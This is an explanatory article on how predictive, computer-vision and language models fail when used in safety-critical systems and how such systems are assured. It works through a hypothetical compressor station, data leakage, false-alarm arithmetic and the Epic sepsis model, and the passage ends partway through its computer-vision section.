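# How Predictive Models, Computer Vision and Language Models Fail in Safety-Critical Systems, and How Each Is Verified and Regulated

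## Safety-critical systems and the three families of machine learning

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include railway signals, radiotherapy machines and the emergency shutdown systems of chemical plants. Computers have run many of these systems for decades, using programs that engineers wrote line by line. In machine learning, a training procedure instead adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Companies now use such models in or near safety-critical systems to forecast equipment failures, detect people in camera images and draft work instructions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the model can fail and what would prevent a wrong output from injuring someone.

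### Hazard, risk and safety function

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) uses a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover to explain IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic equipment that protects people. An operator lifts the cover to clean the blade. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, in this case a blade that still turns while the cover is up. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. It is higher if the blade can take off a hand than if it can only bruise one, and higher if operators lift the cover many times a day than if they lift it less than once a month.

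A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. A hazard analysis determines what the action must be. For a motor-driven blade under a cover, the requirement could be that when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, a switch cuts power to the motor and applies a brake, stopping the blade within one second. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the action must be. IEC 61508 expresses this as a safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with each level representing roughly ten times more risk reduction than the one below. In this example, the blade's interlock must reach SIL 2. That level applies to the whole chain of switch, circuit, contactors, motor and brake, so the interlock does not meet it if the brake is worn, even if the switch is excellent.

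Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. One example is a sensor that shuts off an overheating motor. Heat-resistant insulation on the same motor protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety. The IEC puts removing hazards through design ahead of functional safety. This order also matters for machine learning, because a fence may deal with a hazard more cheaply than a better model.

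### How engineers assure conventional software

Failures in protective equipment are either random hardware failures or systematic failures. Random hardware failures come from wear, as when a contact corrodes or a relay sticks. Engineers cannot predict when a particular part will fail, but they can measure the failure rate over many parts, and a second switch can take over if the first fails. Systematic failures have a fixed cause, such as a wrong specification, a coding error or a bad maintenance instruction, and they persist until someone changes the design or the procedure. Software does not wear out, so its own failures are systematic. Running a second copy of a faulty program does not protect against the fault, because both copies contain it.

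According to IEC (2022), designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures and turned to systematic ones as systems grew more complex. The same overview cites a study by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, of 34 control-system incidents. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%. In nearly two thirds of the incidents, therefore, the primary cause was present before the equipment entered service. The sample is small, but the large share of incidents caused by specification errors explains why conventional assurance begins with the specification.

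Engineers write down what the software must do in every situation, break this into detailed requirements, and link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the test that checks it. For the blade, "cut motor power when the cover switch opens" is linked to a few identifiable lines of code and to a test in which someone opens the switch and times the response. An assessor can follow the links in both directions to find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for. When a test fails, a programmer finds the faulty lines, corrects them and repeats the tests that the change could affect.

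### Where learned behaviour breaks the chain

Learned models lack a link between requirement and implementation. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, traces this gap to the start of a project. The written requirement gets no more specific than "identify humans in an image". Developers then collect examples and the training procedure derives the behaviour from them, so the training data becomes the real specification. If the data contains few pictures of people crouching, the requirement to detect crouching people is in effect weak, even though no document records this and no reviewer agreed to it.

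People choose machine learning for tasks they cannot fully specify, so more careful documentation would not make the specification complete. Anyone who could state the right output for every possible image could program that rule directly and would not need machine learning.

Machine learning also makes the later steps harder. A reviewer can read the program that runs a neural network, and static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) can prove that the program is free of run-time errors. But the network's behaviour is encoded in numerical weights, which may number in the millions and do not correspond one by one to requirements. Testing provides weaker evidence because a learned model's output can change abruptly between similar inputs, so correct results on two images are poor evidence about a third that lies between them. Correcting an error means changing the data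 or the training, which produces a new model, and Adelard expects such changes to introduce errors on inputs unrelated to the original fault. Developers then have to rerun all the tests. A model that kept learning in service would need continual retesting, which is why most safety work assumes that the model stays fixed after training.

The old division between random and systematic failures is also hard to apply to machine learning. The errors of a fixed model are systematic in principle, since they follow from its data and training. But nobody can list the inputs that trigger them, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat them as random and count how often they occur. The resulting error rate holds only while the inputs in use resemble those in the test, so distribution shift (a difference between training data and the data met in use) can make it invalid. A duplicate of the model does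 not add protection as a second switch does, because it fails on the same inputs.

How badly the chain breaks depends on the model. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, accepts that a model can be transparent and sufficiently complete where a known scientific relationship connects its inputs to its outputs. A model that relates two physical quantities by a well-understood curve could go through something close to the ordinary process, but an image classifier could not. For cases like the classifier, IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, calls for "alternative safety arguments" but says engineers had not yet agreed on what would make one sufficient.

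### Predictive, vision and language models

A predictive model takes sensor readings or records and returns a score, a class or a forecast. Its output can be checked against what happens, such as whether a bearing failed within thirty days. This standard is clear, but applying it requires waiting for the outcome, and good maintenance can prevent that outcome from being observed. A crew that replaces a bearing on the model's warning may never learn whether the bearing would have failed.

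A vision model takes images or video and returns detections, classes or positions. People supply the correct answers, for instance by drawing a box around every person in every picture. They will agree on most pictures but disagree on a few, such as whether to box a reflection in a window or a boot sticking out from behind a pump. The size of the input is a greater difficulty, because one colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels holds three million numbers, and no test set covers more than a tiny fraction of the images a camera could produce.

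A language model takes text, and sometimes images, and returns text or calls to software tools. There is seldom one correct answer. Two procedures for isolating a pump can differ in wording and order and both be safe, while a third that reads just as well is unsafe because it omits a valve. Telling them apart requires someone who knows the plant. In a *hazard and operability study*, a team works through the ways a process could deviate from its design. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that language models produced for such studies were semantically valid. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

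Reinforcement learning trains a model to choose actions that maximize a numerical reward. It is a training method rather than a fourth family, and developers can use it on models in all three.

### The roles a model can have

The same model can do very different jobs. The roles below run from the least direct influence on equipment to the most.

| Role | What the model contributes | What can still prevent harm |
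|---|---|---|
| Offline analysis | Patterns in stored data, such as old incident reports | Time to check, and other sources of information |
| Advice to a person | A suggested action that someone must accept | That person's judgement, and protection on the equipment |
| Monitoring with alarms | An alert drawn from live data | A quick human reaction, provided the alarm sounds |
| Control | A valve position or a speed, set without prior approval | Fixed limits on the output, and a separate protection system |
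| Safety function | The command that stops the machine | Often nothing further |

Published scales divide this ladder differently. Adelard grades autonomy, from information through advice and limited control to full autonomy. ISO/IEC grade closeness to the safety function. Their highest usage level covers a model that makes automated decisions inside a safety-related system, and their lowest covers a model so well separated that it cannot affect the safety function. The two measures can rank the same system differently. A model that issues a single stop command has hardly any autonomy, yet a life may depend on it, while a robot in a locked cell may plan all its own movements with little ability to hurt anyone.

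When a monitoring system fails to raise an alarm, the operator has nothing to examine, whereas a person who receives bad advice can at least examine the advice. Frequent false alarms also do damage, because operators learn to ignore the alarms.

A model in control can raise the risk even when a separate system protects the equipment. IET point out that it may increase the number of demands on that system, meaning the occasions on which protection has to act. The arithmetic is short. If dangerous conditions arise once in ten years and the protection fails on one occasion in a hundred, an accident follows about once in 1,000 years. Should an erratic controller produce dangerous conditions every year, the interval drops to 100 years, with no change in the protection itself. (These figures are illustrative.)

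Risk therefore depends on both the method and its role, and a less accurate model that only advises may be safer than a more accurate one that controls the system. A controller that makes one decision every second and gets one in 10,000 wrong makes eight or nine errors a day. An advisory model that makes ten suggestions a week and gets one in five wrong makes two errors a week. If an engineer catches nine in ten of those, one gets through every five weeks on average. These numbers are again illustrative, and many of either model's errors would be harmless.

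The assumption in that comparison that the engineer catches nine in ten wrong outputs is doubtful. Adelard questions whether operators will have the time, experience and knowledge to recognise a wrong output, particularly where a company buys the model in order to employ less skilled staff. The comparison favours an advisory model only if operators actually check its outputs, because an operator who accepts every suggestion is in effect letting the model control the system.

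### What industry reports

There is little evidence on what models are used for in industry. The broadest British source is an HSE study, described in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025). HSE staff entered the uses they knew of into a database, and an anonymous online survey asked people in industry seven questions. The survey ran from August to November 2024 and was shared mainly through LinkedIn. The team removed 47 of the 294 entries, including duplicates, complaints about AI and wishes for future products. The remaining 247 came from 14 sectors, most often logistics and transport, construction, and manufacturing.

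They fall into four areas:

- Health and safety management made up 25.9% of entries. Most of this was text: risk assessments, procedures, training material.
- Control of plant and equipment made up 21.0%, including quarry vehicles, warehouse robots and models that set fill levels in process plants.
- Occupational monitoring, at 16.2%, covered cameras that check protective equipment or exclusion zones, and systems that detect tired drivers.
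- Maintenance systems came to only 3.6%.

The other 82 entries were classed as "Other". These shares are uncertain because a language-processing model sorted the entries, by comparing each description with a description of each category. It was right on about 84% of a sample of 100, and most of its errors were entries that mentioned several uses and so matched no category well. The maintenance figure looks especially unreliable, because a finer sorting of the same entries put 6.1% under drone inspections, which Chambers and colleagues count as maintenance, and another 3.6% under predictive maintenance.

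At least one entry comes close to the top of the ladder. On some refuse trucks, a vision system stops the bin lift from operating while a worker is in the danger zone. At the advisory end, a respondent reported that GPT-4 wrote safety documents with more than 90% accuracy. That entry's assurance field reads "N/A". The entry does not define an accurate document, so the 90% cannot be compared with the much lower figures from the hazard studies. The respondent did restrict the model to low-risk tasks and had managers review its output.

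Respondents worried about people at least as much as about software. They named over-reliance, loss of skill, stress from constant monitoring and operators who stop reacting to warnings. They also listed hazards that a model fails to recognise, poor training data, cyberattacks, and decisions that nobody can explain after an accident. Human review was a common safeguard, and some sites kept a parallel safety system without AI. Nearly a quarter of those who reported computer vision did not know what type of AI it used, so they probably could not have assessed its failures.

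All of this is self-reported. The respondents chose to take part, their knowledge varied widely, and the researchers could not ask anonymous contributors follow-up questions. Chambers and colleagues call the result indicative rather than statistically representative, and warn that parts of it may already be out of date. The responses establish that such uses exist, but not how common they are or how often they go wrong.

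### A compressor station with three models

This section compares the three families using a hypothetical gas compressor station, for which all numbers are illustrative. The station raises the pressure of natural gas to keep it flowing along a pipeline. Its main machine is a compressor on a fast-turning shaft.

Sensors on the compressor's bearings feed a predictive model, which estimates the probability that a bearing will fail within thirty days. The model warns of eight in ten failures. Its role is advisory, since a maintenance planner reads the estimate and decides whether to order an inspection. A conventional vibration switch, which shares nothing with the model, stops the compressor if vibration exceeds a fixed limit.

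A vision model uses a camera to detect people who enter the area around the shaft. It is the most accurate of the station's three models, missing one entry in 1,000. At present it sounds an alarm, and a fixed guard keeps people away from the shaft. The owner would like to remove the guard, because it slows inspections, and have the model stop the shaft instead. That would make the model part of a safety function and the most dangerous of the three. With 200 entries a year while the shaft turns, it would leave the shaft running beside a person about once every five years.

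A language model drafts the steps for isolating equipment before maintenance: which valves to close, which pipe sections to vent, and which electrical breakers to lock. One draft in fifty contains a wrong or missing step. A supervisor compares each draft with the plant drawings and signs it. If the draft omits a valve and the supervisor misses the omission, a technician may open a pipe that still holds pressurized gas.

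A single repair can involve all three families. The vibration model detects a failing bearing, the planner schedules the work, the language model drafts the isolation procedure, and technicians approach the shaft in view of the computer vision system's camera.

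## Predictive models on sensor data and records: how they fail

The compressor station's vibration model takes several steps to turn a bearing's shaking into a warning for the maintenance planner. An accelerometer on the bearing housing produces a signal, and software reduces each stretch of it to a few features, such as the overall vibration level. The trained model combines the features into a score. A threshold determines which scores count as warnings, and an alarm rule determines which warnings reach the planner. If any step goes wrong, the planner sees only a false alarm or, worse, no warning. Hospital models work the same way, using blood pressure, laboratory results and doctors' orders instead of vibration.

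### From sensor to score

An accelerometer that comes loose may report less vibration than the bearing produces, and one that freezes can repeat a plausible value for weeks. Either fault can make a failing bearing look healthy. Gaps in the data are harder to notice, because software usually fills them before the model runs. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) predicted faults in the graphics processors (GPUs) of a ByteDance data centre, where some readings vanished for days. They filled gaps in continuous readings by drawing a straight line between the values on either side. They also gave the model a measure of how much data was missing, so that it could treat filled stretches differently from measured ones.

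A correct sensor reading can also mislead. A GPU runs hot both when it is failing and when it is busy, so Sun and colleagues compared each GPU with others on the same machine that were running the same task. A lone compressor has no similar machines beside it, so its model has to compare its current readings with past ones taken at a similar speed and load.

Features discard most of the signal, and engineers may not know in advance which part to keep. *Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data* (2026) notes that damage to a reciprocating compressor at an oil and gas company changes the data, but that it is not entirely clear which characteristics will change. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (Sánchez Andreu, 2026) shows how much the choice matters, using public recordings of bearings that ran until they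 wore out. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so a perfect model reaches 1 and random guessing 0.5. Overall vibration level alone reached 1.00 in one run and 0.91 in a second. Kurtosis, which measures how spiky a signal is, scored only 0.39 in the second run, so it ranked healthy recordings above worn ones more often than not.

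Thresholds do not always transfer to new data. Sánchez Andreu examined one that was meant to flag 0.1% of healthy data. On healthy recordings not used to set it, one method's scores exceeded the threshold between 0.05% and 16.6% of the time, depending on the run.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Even a model with respectable error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of machine-weeks precede a failure, and a model raises an alarm in 90% of those weeks (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm in 95% of healthy weeks (its specificity). In 100,000 machine-weeks, 100 precede a failure, and the model flags 90 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms, one for each of the 5% of the 99,900 healthy weeks that it wrongly flags. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8%, are true.

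With *p* for the share of weeks that precede a failure, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Engineers and doctors call this share precision or positive predictive value. It depends mostly on specificity, because healthy weeks outnumber the others by 999 to one. At the same sensitivity, specificity would have to reach 99.91% for half the alarms to be true. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here, since a model that never raises an alarm is right in 99.9% of weeks, while this model is right in 95%.

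Test sets also often hide how many of a model's warnings would be false in a plant, because they contain a far larger share of failures. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) tested its model on a standard set of turbofan engine data. The model caught 24 of the 25 engines that needed maintenance and raised three false alarms, so 89% of its warnings were correct. But a quarter of the engines needed maintenance. If only one in 1,000 had needed it, the same error rates would have made about 2.3% of the warnings correct.

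### Moving the threshold

With a higher alarm threshold, a model raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures. The table compares three thresholds on the same 100,000 machine-weeks, using illustrative sensitivities and specificities. The costs come from *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), which assumes that a missed machine-tool failure costs $25,000 and a false alarm costs $500.

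| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 80% | 98 of 100 | 19,980 | 0.5% | $10.0 million |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 90 of 100 | 4,995 | 1.8% | $2.7 million |
| High | 60% | 99.5% | 60 of 100 | 500 | 10.7% | $1.3 million |
| No alarms | 0% | 100% | 0 of 100 | 0 | – | $2.5 million |

At the middle threshold, the model costs more than having no model, even though a missed failure costs fifty times as much as a false alarm. A $500 inspection pays for itself only if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing a $25,000 failure, and the chance at this threshold is slightly lower. If each missed failure cost $1 million instead, the low threshold would be the cheapest of the three, so a setting that suits a repair budget can be badly wrong where a failure can injure someone. These results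 also require crews to keep inspecting after hundreds of false alarms, and people tend to stop.

Data from working solar plants show the same trade-off. In *Decision-Aware Multi-Horizon Fault Prediction for Photovoltaic Inverters*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used such data to estimate the probability of an inverter fault at each of 15 future time steps. They took the highest probability as the risk score and tried a range of thresholds. Even moderate early warning required a disproportionate number of alarms. They conclude that more accurate prediction alone does not make such a system usable.

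An alarm rule can reduce false warnings by requiring more than one high score. The ByteDance system issued a warning only after several recent scores exceeded the threshold, then suppressed repeat warnings for the same GPU and fault during a cooldown period. Sun and colleagues tested the rule on later data from 313 GPUs. For failures of the mechanism that replaces damaged memory rows with spare ones, the full system caught 42% of cases, and 61% of its warnings were correct. When it didn't require repeated high scores, it caught 69% of cases, but only 29% of its warnings were correct. Removing the cooldown made results worse for all four fault types in the study.

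ByteDance then ran a version of the system for a month on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. Every false alarm meant moving workloads, running diagnostics and stress-testing hardware, so the team set the threshold for high precision. The system produced 50 alerts for memory-row failures, and engineers confirmed 40. That 80% precision is good for rare faults, but with so few alerts the long-run figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. ByteDance keeps the total number of such failures confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how many the system missed. That may be tolerable for a data centre, where a missed fault interrupts a computing job, but for a safety-critical machine the number of missed failures is the most important figure.

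### Changes after training

Distribution shift can make all these rates invalid. Statisticians distinguish three kinds, writing *x* for the model's inputs and *y* for the outcome.

- **Covariate shift:** the distribution of *x* changes, while the relation between *x* and *y* stays the same. The station trains its model on winter data, when the shaft turns fast, and then runs the compressor slowly all summer. The physics of bearing wear has not changed, but the model has few examples from this range.
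- **Label shift:** the frequency of *y* changes, while each outcome still produces the same kind of inputs. A supplier delivers a poor batch of bearings and failures triple, though a failing bearing vibrates as it always did. In the worked case, the share of true alarms would rise from 1.8% to 5.1% without any change to the model.
- **Concept drift:** the relation between *x* and *y* itself changes. The station fits a different type of bearing, and a vibration level that used to mean a month of remaining life now means a week.

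Some shifts are part of normal operation. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026), which uses records from compressors in commercial service, describes how the demands on a compressor vary with route, altitude, payload and air temperature, both within every flight and across the fleet. Plants also cause shifts when they change a production process, and *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, warns that such changes can make a model less accurate.

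Engineers can detect covariate shift quickly by comparing new inputs with the training data. Concept drift takes longer to detect because it shows only in outcomes, and a machine may fail only once in 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. An operator with a single compressor cannot wait that long and would have to pool records from many similar machines.

### Leakage from the future and from the test set

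Leakage means that a model's training or evaluation uses information that would not exist when the model makes its prediction. Test results then overstate how well the model will perform in the plant.

Sánchez Andreu found a flaw in his own earlier report that his method warned of bearing failure a median of 190 minutes ahead. The method skipped the first 5% of each bearing's life and used the next 15% as its baseline for normal vibration, but nobody can know when 20% of a bearing's life has passed until the bearing has failed. All 17 warnings came within five minutes of the end of the baseline, so the reported warning time mostly measured how much life was left at that point. When he repeated the test on nine bearings with baselines of fixed length, the method detected six failures, with a median warning of 1.5 minutes. A conventional method with ten simple features detected all nine, with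 a median warning of 74 minutes.

A more common form of data leakage comes from splitting recordings at random. One bearing can yield thousands of short vibration segments, and if some are used for training and others for testing, the model can recognise the individual bearing instead of the fault. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when researchers tested on bearings not used in training. Part of such a drop could come from having fewer bearings left for training, so Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set. Performance still fell on unseen bearings. They also cite a review of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024, only six of which split their data rigorously.

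A fair test for the compressor station would use older records for training and newer ones for testing, with no bearing in both sets. Sun and colleagues split their data by time, as did Kim and colleagues. A buyer who sees 99% accuracy in a brochure should first ask how the vendor split the data.

### Calibration

The station's planner reads the model's output as a probability, which is safe only if the model is calibrated. If it is, about 20% of the bearings it gives a 20% chance of failure will fail. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score from a calibrated model would make the probabilities too low without changing AUROC.

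Training for rare events can spoil calibration. Kim and colleagues gave faults extra weight during training, a common way to stop a model from ignoring them, but such weighting tends to push predicted probabilities too high unless someone corrects them afterwards. With the costs in the table, an inspection is worthwhile above a 2% chance of failure. If the model reports 10% for bearings that fail 1% of the time, the planner will order inspections that appear justified but lose money. Techniques such as conformal prediction can add measured error bounds to a forecast, though they too rely on new data resembling the old.

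### Maintenance and treatment feedback

When crews act on a model's warnings, they change the records used to train the next model. Suppose that 100 bearings would fail without intervention, and the station's model warns of 80. If crews replace all 80 in time, the records show 20 failures, all missed by the model, and 80 bearings that had alarming vibration but did not fail. If a team labels each bearing by whether it failed and retrains on those records, the new model learns to treat alarming vibration as harmless. The old model's measured sensitivity also drops from 80% to zero, even though its warnings let crews prevent 80 failures.

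Good maintenance makes failure data scarce even when no model is in use. In *Vanilla LSTM Predictive Maintenance Model for Scientific Research Facilities*, failures make up 1.21% of observations, which the study attributes to the rarity of failures in well-maintained systems. This scarcity limits the kinds of failure the model could learn.

The remedy is to record the condition of the parts that crews remove after a warning. Whether a bearing is worn or sound, for example, is evidence of whether the warning was right. ByteDance's engineers similarly moved work off a suspect machine and then tested its hardware, so they could check the warning without waiting for a breakdown. If nobody inspects a removed part, analysts can record that it lasted at least until removal and treat its failure date as unknown. Deliberately ignoring some warnings would also produce clean data, but no operator can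 justify that where people could get hurt.

When doctors treat a hospital patient after an alert and the patient recovers, no one can tell from the record whether treatment prevented the predicted illness or the patient would not have developed it anyway. An alert can also make its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct, if it prompts a doctor to order tests and antibiotics and the definition of the illness includes those orders.

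### Forecasts of remaining useful life

Some models predict how long a part, such as a bearing, will last instead of whether it will fail within a fixed period. Their errors are measured in days or operating cycles. A forecast that is too short leads to early replacement, which wastes some labour and part of the bearing's life. A forecast that is too long leaves the bearing in service after it should have been replaced, and the shaft may seize while the planner still expects weeks of running.

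Ordinary error measures treat early and late forecasts of engine failure alike, but the scoring rule that researchers commonly use with NASA's simulated turbofan data penalizes late ones more. If *d* is predicted minus actual remaining life, in cycles, an early forecast (negative *d*) scores exp(−*d*/13) − 1 and a late one scores exp(*d*/10) − 1, and lower totals are better. A forecast 30 cycles early scores about 9, and one 30 cycles late scores about 19. At 50 cycles, the scores are about 46 and 147. A single forecast 50 cycles late therefore adds about as much to the total as 86 forecasts that are each 10 cycles late, which suits a setting where one engine failure outweighs many small planning errors.

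The turbofan study presents its model's tendency to forecast failure early as ideal for safety-critical maintenance, but the model still overestimated remaining life for 35% of the engines, by up to 50.3 cycles. A planner could subtract a margin from every forecast, but a margin large enough for the worst case would retire most engines far too soon. The constants 13 and 10 are also conventions. A plant would have to derive its own from the cost of an early replacement and the harm a late one can cause.

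### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented failure of a predictive model in routine use involves a model for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100.

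In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of a sepsis prediction model, a test on patients from outside the data used to develop it. The study covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and the model calculated a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, about 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About one in eight hospitalizations with an alert involved sepsis. The model caught only 183 septic patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

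Epic had reported better figures. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The model's measured performance therefore depended on how sepsis was defined.

Leakage accounts for more of the gap. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan and changed only which predictions they counted. AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also removed scores from after doctors had ordered treatment or tests that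 suggested they suspected sepsis. Patients' records contain less data at that early stage, which may explain part of the drop, but much of the model's apparent performance came from signs that doctors had already recognised the illness. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

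Sepsis alerts increased when the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with a daily alert rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. Staff had more alerts to deal with, but the study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

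Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, built from decision trees, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites, and the new version was better on every measure. Most alerts were still false because most patients do not have sepsis. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. The alerts were live during the study and could have prompted the antibiotic orders and cultures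 that helped to define sepsis. The study found no rise in recorded sepsis, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

Silent trials, in which the model runs but nobody sees its scores, avoid that feedback. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran one on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). The same scores gave an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they applied. The scores were not probabilities, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Under the definition used to train the model, the average gap between scaled score and observed risk was about five percentage points, which is large given that only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis.

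How alerts are counted matters as much. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently in three hospitals, without local retraining. When they used each patient's highest score, AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they evaluated each prediction over the next eight hours, as a nurse would experience it, AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one lowered AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later true ones. ByteDance's cooldown had the opposite effect, so a muting rule needs to be tested together with its model. Hospitals that retrain the model may get a higher AUROC than 0.62. Dutta and colleagues retrained it and found 0.84 over the same eight-hour window.

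Version 2 is an improvement, but its history is also a reason to test it locally before turning on alerts. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations used version 2, while more than 100 still ran the original. Replacing a medical model is partly a regulatory matter, but the organizations still running the original were relying on a version with years of published evidence against it.

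### Advantages of this family

Researchers could carry out the sepsis studies because they could count the outcomes the models were meant to predict. Even if they disagreed about how to define sepsis, they could calculate results under each definition. Industrial outcomes are often clearer, if someone records them. *HydroPrior*, a warning method for bearing vibration in hydropower plants, scored its warnings against stand-in events in the signal because checking them against real faults would require maintenance logs.

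These models also tend to have few inputs. The conventional bearing method that beat Sánchez Andreu's neural network used ten features, whereas a camera image contains millions of numbers. An engineer can plot ten features, set limits for each and see which values the training data don't cover. Experts can base these limits on their knowledge of the equipment. *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry* (2025) combines learned models with rules that define the normal range of each measurement, including separate rules for idle equipment.

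Operators can also check sensor readings against physical laws. Compressing a gas heats it, so gas that enters the station's compressor at 15 °C and leaves at one and a half times the pressure should come out at roughly 50 °C (an illustrative figure). If the outlet sensor reads 20 °C while the pressure gauges show normal compression, at least one instrument is wrong, and the operator should distrust the model's score until someone finds out which.

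*Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (2026) tests a physical check on sensor readings from a benchmark wind farm with seven turbines. A physical model predicts what the sensors should read, and a statistical test flags differences larger than the model's uncertainty can explain. The method detected a stuck blade-angle sensor in 0.7 seconds, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%, but it missed three of nine faults. It was designed to limit false alarms rather than maximise sensitivity, and its simplified physics left out some of the turbine's behaviour. Such a check can expose an impossible reading, but it will miss a worn part whose readings stay within the model's uncertainty.

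## Computer vision: how it fails

An engineer at the compressor station can check a temperature reading against the physics of compressed gas, but no equation gives the image a camera should produce when a technician kneels beside the shaft. The vision model has to find the technician from patterns of light and colour, and if it fails, its output is the same as for an empty room.

### From scene to decision

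A lens focuses light onto a sensor, which measures brightness and colour at each pixel. The camera then adjusts the exposure, compresses the picture and sends it to a computer. No later step can recover detail that these steps lose. If the picture is 1,000 pixels high and the camera's vertical view spans 60 degrees, a person 1.7 m tall standing 20 m away is about 74 pixels high. If the software halves the picture's height and width to save computing time, the person is about 37 pixels high and a hand about four.

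A detector, usually a neural network, searches the picture for objects. For each candidate it returns a box, a class such as "person" and a confidence score. Software discards candidates with scores below a threshold. It also merges boxes that overlap heavily, because the detector often proposes several for one object. Merging can remove the box around a person who stands partly behind another.

A tracker links detections from successive frames, so that ten boxes in ten frames become one person walking at a certain speed. A decision rule then acts on the result, and might stop the shaft once the detector finds a person in the marked zone in three consecutive frames. This rule prevents a false detection in a single frame from stopping the shaft, but it can fail even with a fairly good detector. If the detector repeatedly finds a technician in two frames and misses the third, it is right two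 thirds of the time, but the shaft never stops.

### Four kinds of error

A computer vision system can fail to report an object in view (a missed detection) or report an object that isn't there (a false detection). It can also detect a real object but give it the wrong class or position. The consequences depend on what the system controls.

| Error | Machine guard | Vehicle | Medical scan |
|---|---|---|---|
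| Missed detection | The shaft keeps turning beside a person | The car drives into the object | A tumour goes untreated |
| False detection | The shaft stops for no reason | The car brakes hard in traffic | A healthy patient has further tests, perhaps a biopsy |
| Wrong class | A person labelled as a trolley does not stop the shaft | The car predicts the wrong movement | A malignant growth passes as benign |
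| Wrong position | A person inside the zone appears to be outside it | The car brakes late or steers the wrong way | A surgeon or radiation beam targets the wrong tissue |

For a machine guard, a missed detection is the dangerous error because it leaves the shaft running, as do two other errors in the same column. A false detection reduces production time and becomes dangerous indirectly if crews tire of the stops and bypass the camera. Because a stopped shaft is safe, the designer can set a low confidence threshold and accept some needless stops.

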